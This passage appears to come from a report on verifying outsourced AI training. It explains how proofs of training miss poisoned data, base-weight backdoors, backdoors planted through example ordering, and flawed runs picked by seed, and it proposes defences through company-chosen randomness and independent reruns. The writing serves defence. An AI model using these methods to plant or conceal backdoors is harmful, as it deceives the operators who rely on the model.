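A proof of training shows that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure was safe or that the data and base model were clean. Suppose a contractor has slipped 250 false notes into the maintenance system. The company commits to all 10,000 notes, the vendor trains on exactly those notes, and the proof is valid, but the model has still learned from the false notes. A backdoor in the base weights could also survive fine-tuning that the vendor carried out honestly and proved step by step. The same limits apply to an attested run in confidential hardware and to a run that three cloud providers have repeated.

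The agreement also has to fix the random choices made in training. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by changing the order of the training examples. A vendor free to choose the order could pick a harmful one and then truthfully prove that it used that order. The vendor could also train many honest versions with different random numbers and deliver the one with the most useful flaw. If the company supplies the random numbers after the vendor has committed to everything else, the vendor can do neither. This would also stop the undetectable backdoors that depend on the trainer's choice of random numbers.

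If the training happens in its own server room, the electricity company can do much of this without cryptography. It already has the notes, the base weights and the machine. It can give the vendor's engineer a list of random numbers, require a checkpoint every 25 steps, and have its own staff repeat a random selection of intervals after the engineer has left. Because the staff can use the same chips and software, their results should closely match the engineer's if the engineer trained the model honestly, so a much smaller tolerance would be enough. The staff need to know how to rerun a training program, which is considerably easier than designing one.
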